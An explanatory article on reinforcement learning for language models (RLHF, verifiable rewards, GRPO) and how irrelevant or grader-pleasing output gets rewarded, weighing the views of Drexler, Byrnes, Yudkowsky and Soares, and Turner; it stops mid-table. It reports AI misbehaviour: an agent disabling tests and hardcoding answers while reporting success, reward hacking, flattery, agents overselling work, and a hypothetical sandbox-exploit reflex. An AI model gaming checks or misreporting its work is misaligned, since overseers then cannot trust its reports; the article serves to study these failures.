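# Rewarding generative models for useful output, and the risk of rewarding irrelevant output unnoticed

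## How rewards turn a text predictor into a useful system

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other content by sampling from patterns it has learned from existing examples. The best-known kind is the language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it so that its output serves the people who use it. Much of post-training relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

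The score usually covers the whole output. If an answer solves the user's problem but then adds two irrelevant paragraphs, training can reinforce those paragraphs along with the solution, even though nobody chose to reward them. How easily this happens depends on the training method.

### What a pretrained model does

In *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024) define a generative model as one that mimics the unknown process behind a set of observations closely enough for its samples to look like further observations from the same source. For a language model, the observations are web pages, books and other writing, which it handles as tokens (words or pieces of words). Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats these steps.

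This procedure treats a question like any other text. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the *RLHF Book* (print edition July 2026), gives the example of "What is the capital of France?". A pretrained model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because a list of questions is plausible text. Fortune (2022) described a similar problem with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well produce more phrases resembling the request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributed this partly to GPT-3 being trained to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what the user wanted.

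Sometimes the answer is buried in irrelevant text. The RLHF Book shows Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, completing "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush and adds one sentence with the dates of his two terms. The user had not asked for the dates, but most readers would probably welcome them, so even in this small case it takes judgement to separate relevant from irrelevant output.

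Post-training normally begins with imitation. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on answers it generated itself, so it can also make bad answers less likely.

### One step of training

With a school arithmetic problem as the prompt, one step runs like this:

1. The training program draws the prompt from a dataset.
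2. The model generates several outputs, say four. They differ because the program samples each token at random from the model's probabilities.
3. A grader scores each output. The grader is whatever assigns the reward: a person, another model or an automatic checker.
4. An optimisation algorithm shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that the better-scoring outputs become more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely.

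Suppose two of the four outputs reach the right answer and score 1, while the other two score 0, so the average is 0.5. An output's advantage is its score minus this average, which gives +0.5 for each correct output and −0.5 for each wrong one. Group Relative Policy Optimisation, an algorithm that *DéjàQ* (2026) credits with strong results in mathematics, estimates advantages from a group of samples in broadly this way. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), uses a second network to estimate the expected score. If one of the two correct outputs in the example includes a digression on the history of arithmetic, its advantage is still +0.5, and the update raises the probability of the whole output, including the digression.

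The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next token or action a probability. An episode is one complete attempt. Training in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* used 1 million episodes, and in each one the policy summarised one article and received one reward. A reward like this, which scores the finished output only as a whole, is an outcome reward. End-to-end training uses the reward for the final result to adjust the probability of everything the model generated, including any reasoning it wrote before the answer and any actions it took.

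Franceschelli and Musolesi treat the text so far as the state of the environment and the next token as an action, while the RLHF Book treats the entire response as one action. These two descriptions of the same procedure agree in practice because the grader gives a reward only after the last token.

### People, reward models and verifiers as graders

Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can practically score. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this by training a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or video games and picked the better clip in each pair. The reward model learned to give scores that matched their choices, and the policy was trained to maximise those scores. A simulated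 robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, gathered in less than an hour, although it is hard to write a reward for backflips by hand.

This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a pretrained language model, GPT-2. People chose the best of four outputs. About 5,000 choices were enough to change the style of a text, while summarising took 60,000. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3 across a broad range of tasks, drawn mostly from requests that OpenAI's customers had submitted to earlier instruction-trained versions of the model. Contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then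 used PPO to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight changes to the data collection.

The reward model's numbers have a definite meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

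P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If output A's reward score is one point higher than output B's, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. With a two-point lead, it is about 88%. That single score combines everything that influenced people's choices, including relevance. The choices are also noisy, and the contractors who supplied the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

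From late 2024, a different grader became more common. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the output against a fixed criterion. The verifier may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run a set of tests on code. In the simplest form, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company, made the approach popular. According to the RLHF Book, its developers trained it extensively on verifiable reasoning problems, then finished with a stage that mixed verifiable rewards and reward models.

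A verifier applies its criterion consistently, but it checks only what that criterion covers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists side effects that have accompanied the gains, including models following instructions less closely and abstaining less readily from answering.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026) lists human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics as the three main parts of the mix of rewards in use in 2026. A rubric breaks the quality of a response into explicit criteria. A language model acting as a judge assesses each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one reward. Rubrics extend training to tasks that have no single right answer, but they depend heavily on the judge. Developers may also reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness. Outsiders do not know in what proportions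 the leading companies combine these rewards, because the companies have not released full details of their training.

### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

A reward model is reliable only for outputs resembling those it learned from. Hard training against it can push the policy towards outputs of a quite different kind, where high scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the quantity that training maximises becomes

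expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's and is zero when the two are identical. β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single output y to a prompt x, the penalty subtracts β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) from the reward. If training has made an output ten times as likely as it was at the start, and β is 0.1, the penalty lowers its reward by about 0.23 points. RLHF and RLVR use the same formula with different graders.

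One of several reasons Ziegler and colleagues gave for the KL penalty was to keep text coherent and on topic, since people in their style tasks judged only the style of a continuation. This worked because the pretrained model they started from already tended to stay on a passage's subject. But the penalty measures only distance from the starting model. If that model often padded its answers, the penalty will not discourage padding, and it may discourage terse answers because they are unusual.

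An accident during that project showed how little of the designers' intent the objective contains. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The text stayed fluent, but the researchers had told the labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after training had finished.

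### Three kinds of irrelevant output

Off-topic output is content or action that does not serve the request. A tangent is a stretch of such content inside an otherwise useful output. Off-topic output comes in three kinds, with different risks.

Padding changes neither the score nor anything outside the text. The digression on the history of arithmetic is padding if the verifier checks only the final answer. It uses the reader's time and the operator's computing power. Ouyang and colleagues noted that InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. The hedges resemble padding, but it is hard to say whether they strictly were, because the contractors may have liked them and rated those answers higher.

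Some content, possibly including hedges, sways the grader without helping the user. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes verbose, confident-sounding responses that score well but are no more helpful. It also describes a clearer case, in which a policy repeats rare tokens that are useless to any reader because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Real cases are often mixed. The GPT-2 summariser of 2019 learned to copy whole sentences from the article. On news stories, only 2.5% of its sentences were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people. OpenAI suspected that the labelers, who wanted to work fast, picked whichever summary copied. But copying also made the summaries more accurate, with 29 of 30 checked summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 before training. The reward was a single number that combined the gain in accuracy with any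 effect of the labelers' shortcut.

An agent, meaning a model that can use tools, can take side actions that affect the world. While repairing a faulty program as asked, it might also delete a log file, change a setting or send a message to a stranger. A user can skip a dull paragraph, but no score given to the episode will restore a deleted file. RLHF as researchers first applied it to language models did not account for such effects, because each episode ended once the model had produced one text. One response is to grade the whole trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's steps. *RUBAS* (2026) does this with rubrics, but it describes the use of rubric rewards for agent safety as underexplored.

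The same text can affect the reward under one grader but not under another. An unnecessary paragraph doesn't change the score from a verifier that ignores it, but it raises the score from a judge model that favours length.

### Bounded tasks and open-ended agents

The room for irrelevant output depends on the task. A bounded task, such as a sudoku puzzle, has a fixed goal, a limited set of actions, a definite end and a complete check of the result. An open-ended agent uses tools over many steps, and nobody has fully specified or checked the goal and the effects. An example is an assistant that has access to a person's email, calendar and payment card and is told to "sort out my trip to Lisbon".

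| Feature | Sudoku | Assistant arranging a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | Fill the grid according to the rules | Price, comfort and timing left unstated |
| Limited actions | Write a digit from 1 to 9 in an empty cell | Send any email, fill in any web form, spend money |
| Definite end | The grid is full | Bookings may need changes until the traveller is home |
| Complete check | Every row, column and box holds each digit once | The traveller sees the itinerary and few of the steps behind it |

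The features support one another. A sudoku check can safely ignore everything outside the grid because the solver can only write digits inside it. If the solver also had an email account, the same check would be incomplete because it would not cover the emails.

Many tasks fall in between. A chatbot's answer has a definite end and consists only of text, but the goal is often vague and the grader sees only some of what matters. A mathematics problem with a known solution has a fixed goal, but the check may cover only the final number and not the working, whereas a proof checker such as Lean tests each step. Even a game can lose the fourth feature while keeping the others. When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong on human-style comparisons gathered only at the start, the reward model captured just part of the true score. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points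 but not to win them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

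## Three views of what reward training produces

The Pong agent learned to prolong its rallies, which nobody wanted it to do. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such habits. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, argues that because training selects for usefulness, it produces systems that respond to tasks without having goals of their own. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects models to learn whatever behavior their grader accepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect training to give models preferences that nobody chose.

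The disagreement affects how to interpret irrelevant output. A paragraph of padding looks the same whether it is a harmless leftover, a trick that works on the grader, or an early sign of something the model would pursue in other settings.

### Drexler: training selects for usefulness

In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), Drexler argues that people base their expectations of AI on animals. Every intelligent creature they have met is a product of evolution, so they expect intelligence to bring goals, self-preservation and competition for resources. He prefers to treat AI as a pool of capabilities that people can direct and combine.

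His argument rests on what does the selecting. In evolution, selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that fails to survive and reproduce passes nothing on, so self-preservation comes before everything else. AI development selects other things, at four levels:

| What developers select | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Parameters (the model's weights) | Fewer errors on the training tasks |
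| Architectures | Efficient learning and good performance |
| Training procedures | Useful systems, reliably produced |
| Training data | The desired behaviour after training |

The survival of an individual system is not in this list. Failure also works differently, because a half-trained model that performs badly still provides information about which way to adjust its weights, while a dead animal contributes nothing more.

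Drexler calls the default result responsive agency. The system applies its intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role, and it has no need to act in between. He compares this to breeding domestic animals. People bred dogs for work and company, and cattle for docility and yield, which made these animals less fit for life in the wild. Dairy cows, for example, give far more milk than their wild ancestors did but depend on people to manage them.

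The comparison partly counts against Drexler, since a cow still has appetites and a sheepdog may try to herd children. He can answer that the cow's ancestors had drives before anyone bred them, while a language model starts with none. But he concedes that the model is trained on human writing, which is full of people seeking power and trying to stay alive. Models learn these patterns and can reproduce them in contexts that trigger them. He considers the patterns easier to change than an animal's drives, because they depend on context and nothing else in the system is organised around them.

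Reinforcement learning looks like the hardest case for this view, because it trains a system to get as much reward as possible. Drexler's reply is that a system trained to win a game is not thereby trained to want to play often, or at all. The quantity that training raises shows why. Leaving out the penalty for drift, it is

the average of r(x, y), over tasks x from a dataset D and outputs y from the policy π.

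Training adjusts the policy π but not D, which the developer fixes. If each episode is one game, the training program decides when a game begins and how many there are. A policy that would seek extra games scores no better per game than one that would not, so no update favours it. Once the model wins every game, each output earns the average score, so the advantage is zero and the updates that depend on it stop. In Drexler's terms, rewards are changes to parameters and do not add up to utilities, meaning amounts of something the system values.

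The argument depends on where an episode ends. If a single episode let the model start new games and added up the points from all of them, a policy that kept playing would earn more, and training would favour it. The Pong agent could not choose how many episodes it played, but it could influence how long a rally lasted, and it learned to prolong them.

Drexler's older work centres on boundaries of this kind. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each performing tasks of bounded scope and duration. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, Drexler described current systems as doing something "that someone supposedly wants in bounded time with bounded resources". The 2019 report treats end-to-end reinforcement learning as powerful but bounded in scope, and argues that reinforcement learning systems do not seek their rewards. It also argues that strong optimisation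 is a strong constraint, because pressure to do a task well focuses a system more closely on that task. If so, harder training should reduce irrelevant output, at least where that output makes the system worse at the task. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that the report's model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

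Drexler is still concerned about the results. Developers can select only for perceived value, meaning what seems valuable to the people and programs judging the output. Social media companies optimised their feeds for engagement, and Drexler blames those feeds for addiction and polarisation, even though the feeds had no goals of their own. Language models could likewise become very good at giving users what they appear to want while harming users' judgement and values. A mild example would be an unnecessarily long answer that looks thorough.

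Yudkowsky and Soares make the most direct objection. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, from the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine asking an AI to cure Alzheimer's disease, then cancer, then ageing. They think a simple drug might cure Alzheimer's, but that curing ageing would take a system that keeps going when it hits an obstacle, works out what it needs to know, and designs and runs its own experiments. Training that rewards success on such tasks will also reward persistence. They see early signs of this in the driven behaviour of OpenAI's o1 model during a computer-security exercise, and they stress that it had been trained to solve puzzles generally, not to hack.

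Drexler answers that people already do very large jobs without giving the whole job to one determined individual. Planning teams propose options, decision-makers choose among them, operational units carry out defined tasks, and others monitor the results. AI systems could fill these roles, each with limited authority and resources. He adds that the burden of proof is uneven, because his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI would become a dangerous agent, while he must show only that some designs avoid this.

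That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger is unavoidable, but it is much weaker evidence of what companies will build. A company that can sell one agent to do an entire job has a reason not to break the job up. Drexler himself lists reinforcement learning through interaction with an environment as one source of what he calls contingent agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that results from particular conditions and design choices.

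In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning (on examples with known answers) are not. Reinforcement learning responds to the consequences of outputs, so the resulting system uses the effects of its outputs on its later inputs to do well over a whole episode. Drexler can accept this, since an agent in Butlin's sense need not want anything after the episode ends. But Butlin's view still implies that reinforcement learning adds agency that imitation does not produce.

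The other debate is about natural selection among AI systems. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, describes Dan Hendrycks's argument that such selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Drexler's comparison with breeding counters this argument only while people do the selecting, so it would not apply to systems that spread by copying themselves.

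### Byrnes: models learn whatever their grader lets through

If developers select for perceived value, a great deal depends on what the grader perceives. Byrnes took up this subject in 2026, in response to *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a long post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. He matched four training signals to four kinds of misbehaviour:

| Training signal | Typical misbehaviour | Byrnes's example |
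|---|---|---|
| Imitation of existing text | Any vice found in human writing | Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, which tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife |
| Human approval | Flattery | GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model |
| Automatic verifier | Passing the check by any means, like a genie granting a wish too literally | The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
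| Approval from another model | Tricking the judge when it is out of its depth | Coding agents that oversell their work |

Imitation is the only one of the four that involves no grader. The other three differ in what they accept. A verifier accepts any output that passes, even if the model produced it in a way the developers did not intend. A judge model can interpret instructions in ordinary language and roughly follow their intent, so Byrnes does not expect it to lead to overly literal misbehaviour. But the judge may fail to follow a complicated task, and a model trained over many episodes to get its approval will learn where it makes mistakes.

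A model with random weights would be useless, but it would not flatter anyone or cheat on a test. Such recognisable behaviour is too unlikely to arise by chance, so some stage of training must have produced it. The table is based on this argument, which also applies to tangents. If a model regularly ends its answers with an unrequested list of further tips, either such lists were common in the text it imitated or some grader rewarded answers that contained them.

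Byrnes expects the more heavily used signals to have stronger effects. He also notes that misbehaviour can pass from one training stage to another. If developers train a second model to imitate the outputs of a model that learned to satisfy a verifier by any means, the second model can acquire the same ruthlessness without ever being trained against a verifier itself. Identifying which signal caused the misbehaviour may therefore require knowing a model's whole training history, which outsiders rarely do. Byrnes acknowledges that he relies largely on other people's reports, and that he is classifying behaviour rather than making claims about hidden motives.

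One commenter questioned the line between human and model graders. People who grade for AI companies often read long transcripts and score them against a rubric, just as a judge model does, and judge models can play the role of a human with particular tastes. Flattering a person and tricking a judge model would then be the same strategy of finding whatever raises the grader's score. Byrnes replied that the two could be lumped together, but that what wins over a person doesn't exactly match what wins over a model. He suggested that it might also matter whether the approval is meant to make a model better behaved or more capable.

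The commenter's objection makes two rows of the table harder to tell apart, but it doesn't weaken the main claim. If anything, it means the practical problem is worse, because replacing people with judge models, or the reverse, won't remove padding that both rate highly.

### Why models do not cheat all the time

Nostalgebraist argues that if models simply learned to satisfy graders by any means, they should be far more trouble to use than they are. The research organisation METR found so much cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, that it could not give the model a meaningful score. Yet nostalgebraist uses the model almost every day and does not recall seeing it cheat. Much of this use is discussing software design, where there is no hidden answer to steal. A model that looked for one anyway would waste so much time that nobody would pay for it.

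Part of the explanation offered distinguishes reflexes from the flexible pursuit of reward by how behaviour responds to new evidence. Suppose a model has a stock phrase that judge models liked during training, and a user explains that the phrase is annoying. A model pursuing approval would drop it for that user. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can be persuaded that such a trick isn't working, and can explain eloquently why not, but then does it again, as a reflex would.

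The post also gives a hypothetical example of a reflex in an agent. Every training environment has the same trivial security flaw, and exploiting it always raises the score. The model might learn the specific command that exploits the flaw without learning anything general about escaping from restricted environments. Once in use, it would start each session by running that command, which refers to a folder the user's computer does not have. It might try the command again between stretches of useful work, and give inconsistent explanations when asked why. This is a pure example of a side action, because the command earned reward in training but is of no use to anyone afterward.

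Exam-like tasks tend to look different from real users' requests, and nostalgebraist argues that models can usually tell them apart. A model could then pursue the score relentlessly on exam-like tasks and behave sensibly with real users, much as a former student doesn't look for a marking scheme at work. The post presents this as a hypothesis that researchers could test and that may be wrong.

In the comments, a researcher whose work the post criticises objected that it puts too much weight on personal experience, and that models regularly cheat in ordinary coding work. nostalgebraist agreed that this sounded plausible and said the post's claim was about differences between contexts. Another commenter suspected that supervision explained those differences, because graded episodes also tend to be long runs with nobody checking in. This commenter had written a few hundred tests, told an agent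 to keep working until they all passed, and come back hours later to a report of success. The agent had disabled 15 of the tests as "impossible" and written the expected answers directly into the code for 10 others.

Both explanations fit that case, because a task with a long list of tests to pass looks like an exam and is also unsupervised. Separating them would require an experiment that changes only one of these features of the same task. A third commenter, whose view was closer to Byrnes's, suggested that everyday good behaviour also comes from reinforcement learning, but with more realistic prompts and graders whose criteria are harder to guess. On this view, doing what the user wants is the easiest way to score well.

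### Yudkowsky and Soares: training leaves preferences nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares are more interested in what produces a behaviour than in which behaviour a grader rewards. In another part of their book's online material, on why an AI would pursue anything besides its training target, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colours, and any of these preferences could lead it to paint the barn. They think it would most likely end up with a mixture of preferences.

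If two sets of preferences lead to the same behaviour on every training task, they earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either. They may still lead to different behaviour on a task that wasn't in training. For example, an AI that likes bright colours might paint a barn as asked, then do something strange with the leftover paint.

Their main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to reproduce by keeping traits that led to more descendants. People ended up wanting hot meals, attractive partners and popular friends. These desires led to enough descendants for a very long time, until people invented birth control and could have sex without having children. Few people now try to donate to sperm and egg banks, even though donating could give them hundreds of offspring.

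Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll offering respondents a deal in which $1 would cause a million children to be born with one of the respondent's chromosomes. Since a person has 46 chromosomes, this is the genetic equivalent of about 21,739 children. More than 1,500 people answered, and about 49% turned it down. At a price of $10,000, only 30% said they would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll very seriously, since the sample was not representative and the offer came from a "shady superbeing", but it does illustrate their point that many people are lukewarm about what selection favoured.

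On one view, a chatbot's present politeness is an equilibrium: internal mechanisms push its behaviour in different directions, and under current conditions the result is friendly and helpful, with some minor oddities. A more capable model, or one with more control over its surroundings, might reach a different equilibrium in which the oddities become prominent. A preference for tangents could be one such oddity. It wastes a few seconds of the reader's time in a chatbot, but could matter much more in a system that decides for itself how to spend its time.

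Critics have challenged the comparison with evolution on several grounds. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* reconstructs the argument in three steps: evolution is like the measure of error used to train a model; people do not want to minimise that measure; so AI systems will not want to minimise theirs. The essay objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but accepts that the argument can be rebuilt without assuming that it is or does. This objection alone therefore does not defeat the argument.

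Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* makes a more substantial criticism of a related forecast, in which an AI's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope attributes humanity's own leap to a peculiarity of evolution. Each brain learns during one lifetime and then dies, taking most of its knowledge with it. Progress became fast when people found ways to pass knowledge on. AI developers do not have this problem, because they use most of their computing power to train one large model instead of spreading it over millions of short-lived learners.

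Pope's criticism weakens the case for expecting a sudden break like the one in human history. It weakens the barn example less, because that example requires no leap in ability, only that several sets of preferences fit the same training record. Yudkowsky and Soares show that a model could have unwanted preferences and still score well. But the barn example does not show that the preferences a model actually acquires will be dangerous, or even that they will differ much from the intended ones. Finding out to what extent real models acquire unwanted preferences requires experiments.

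### Turner: the same mechanism, with less alarm

Alex Turner, whose doctorate was on the theory of reinforcement learning, starts from a similar picture of training but reaches a less alarming conclusion. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that a trained system will not normally seek reward. Instead, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, or, in his phrase, "chisels cognitive grooves" into the model.

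His example is a robot that puts away rubbish. A person presses a button whenever a piece of rubbish lands in the bin, and each press strengthens the computations that just ran, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out that the button causes these updates, it could seize the button, but nothing in its training has strengthened plans for doing so. An intelligent robot that cares about putting rubbish away would also have a reason to leave the button alone, because it would see that rewarding itself for button-pressing would make it stop caring about rubbish.

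Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward does not guarantee agents that want reward. He points out, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce creatures that single-mindedly pursue it. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for whatever always accompanies reward. In an example very close to the barn one, an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, so training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

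Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from the loose connection between reward and preference that developers cannot know what they are getting from training. Turner concludes from the same premise that developers should stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise, and instead treat reward as a tool for building good habits of thought. In a follow-up essay, he writes that alignment looks much easier to him than it did in mid-2022.

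In that essay, Turner also responds to people who took widespread reward hacking as proof that he was wrong. The term covers both specification gaming, where the model finds an unintended way to produce high-scoring output, such as writing the expected test results into a program, and reward optimisation, where it seeks the reward signal for its own sake. Turner says his argument was only ever about reward optimisation, while nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming. The distinction is real, but it offers little reassurance about irrelevant output, because a model can learn to pad its answers without seeking reward if the grader scores padded answers higher.

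Turner has retracted one part of the original argument. In 2022 he thought that a system early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Language models are trained on text about rewards, and about AI systems that seek them, before reinforcement learning begins, so he now accepts that it could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a system into a reward optimiser unprompted, and he has published criteria for proving him wrong. One requirement is that, when a system can either get reward without completing the task or complete the task without reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across a wide range of tasks.

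His claim was also narrower than its title. It covered methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan ahead with a model of the world. Turner suggested in a footnote that the key factor is probably how much of a system's computation comes from search while it is running. This matters for proof search, where a program explores thousands of possible steps and keeps only those that lead to an accepted proof. Its programmers wrote it to optimize for the checker's acceptance, whatever habits the underlying model has learned.

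### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to six questions:

1. **Can a reward for the result separate relevant from irrelevant content?** Drexler's claim that strong optimisation sharpens focus requires irrelevant content to lower the score. On Turner's account, reward could strengthen habits that merely tend to come before success.
2. **Do graders notice irrelevant output?** Most of Byrnes's account depends on this. It matters to Drexler too, because perceived value is only as good as the perception.
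3. **Do penalties remove it?** Drexler regards learned patterns as modifiable, so he has reason to expect that they can. Byrnes's reasoning suggests that a penalty is one more signal with its own blind spots. Yudkowsky and Soares would ask whether a penalty changes the underlying preferences or only how they show up in training.
4. **What does an exact checker settle?** It removes the chance to charm or confuse a judge. It also creates the conditions in which Byrnes expects a model to satisfy the letter of a rule by any available route.
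5. **What changes in an open-ended agent?** Drexler would limit the agent's authority and resources. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such limits are compatible with the hardest tasks.
6. **Does a rewarded habit become something the model pursues?** The reflexes that nostalgebraist describes persist when they no longer serve any purpose. A pursuit would adapt to new circumstances, and that would make it more useful to a developer and more dangerous when it goes wrong.

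Applied to a proof searcher, in which a model proposes steps and a proof checker accepts or rejects them, and to an agent with tools, the four accounts imply different things:

| Account | Proof searcher | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | A bounded service with no interest in mathematics beyond the task; pointless steps survive only where they cost nothing | Stays on task if people limit its role and resources; the main danger is that it learns to please |
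| Byrnes | Produces anything the checker accepts, including ugly or padded proofs and any that exploit a badly stated theorem | Takes whatever side actions raise the score, and misreports its work where the judge is weak |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Gives correct proofs whatever its preferences, which have little room to show themselves | Its preferences affect what it does in new settings, and matter more as it becomes more capable |
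| Turner | Repeats habits that preceded accepted proofs; any direct pursuit of acceptance comes from the search program | Carries its trained habits into new work, most of them useful; seeking reward for its own sake is possible but not the default |

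## Whether a reward for the result can separate relevant from irrelevant content

Drexler's claim that strong optimisation keeps a system on its task does not cover tangents that leave the score unchanged. The effect of training on these tangents depends on how the update uses a single score to change the probabilities of hundreds of tokens.

### From one reward to every token

The usual method is the policy gradient, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, derive for language models. Below, ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the model's weights to raise a quantity fastest. With an outcome reward, the derivation takes five steps:

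1. Training tries to raise the average reward. For a prompt x this is J = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y), which multiplies the probability of each possible output y by its reward and adds up the results.
2. Changing the weights changes an output's probability but not its reward, so ∇J = Σ ∇π(y|x) r(x, y).
3. No program can add up every possible output. But calculus gives ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns the sum into an average over outputs that the model actually samples: ∇J = average of r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x).
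4. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token.
5. Subtracting a baseline b, such as the average reward for the prompt, doesn't change the result on average. Probabilities add up to 1, so a push of equal strength on every output cancels itself out.

The result is

∇J = average of (r(x, y) − b) × Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens).

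The advantage, r(x, y) − b, does not depend on t, so the same value multiplies the term for every token, including those in a digression. The tokens' probabilities still change by different amounts, because a probability already close to 1 can rise only a little.

### When the push on a tangent cancels out

One update can therefore reinforce a useless tangent, but over many updates, correct answers without the tangent push its probability down. Suppose a model produces 100 answers, 20 with a tangent and 80 without, and 70% are correct in both groups. The baseline is 0.7, so a correct answer has an advantage of +0.3 and a wrong one −0.7. Of the 20 answers with the tangent, 14 are correct and 6 are wrong, so their advantages add up to 14 × 0.3 − 6 × 0.7 = 0.

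More generally, if the model starts the tangent with probability p, the average push on that choice is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the tangent − average reward without it).

When the two averages are equal, training neither spreads the tangent nor removes it, but Drexler's argument requires training to remove it. Training removes a tangent only where the tangent lowers the reward. For example, if the training program cuts answers off at a fixed length, a long tangent may leave no room for the solution.

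The push also fails to cancel when a tangent is correlated with success. Sometimes the extra text helps, as when an apparent aside leads the model to check its work. But a tangent can also spread by accompanying something else that helps. For example, a model might solve half its problems by algebra, which works 80% of the time, and half by trial and error, which works 40% of the time. It adds a historical aside to half of its algebraic answers and a tenth of the others, so 30% of all answers contain one. Once training has taught the model always to use algebra, 50% of its answers contain an aside, although the aside never helped. This is a version of Turner's point that selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it.

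Small samples are another source of error. Suppose half of all answers are correct and a useless tangent appears in ten answers in a batch. The chance that seven or more of those ten are correct is about 17%, and the update will then reinforce the tangent. If the tangent appears in 1,000 answers, the chance that 700 or more are correct is practically zero. Luck can make a rare quirk more or less common, but it poorly explains a habit that has grown steadily over thousands of updates.

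A grader that gives a small bonus for the tangent has a steadier effect. Outputs with the tangent then earn more on average than outputs without it, by the size of the bonus, so each batch on average pushes the model toward including it. In the most widely used algorithm for verifiable rewards, even a bonus of 0.1 often matters beside a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

### How GRPO magnifies a small bonus

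Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and sets the advantage of each to

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The group mean serves as the baseline and, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, estimates the reward the model can expect on that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation puts prompts with different spreads of reward on the same scale. Estimating both quantities from one small group distorts the update slightly, but *SocialRL* (2026) shows that this distortion shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the group size.

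To illustrate the division, suppose four answers are all correct and the grader gives an extra 0.1 to each of the two that contain a tangent. In a second group, one answer with a tangent and one without are wrong.

| Answer | Reward, all correct | Advantage | Reward, half wrong | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
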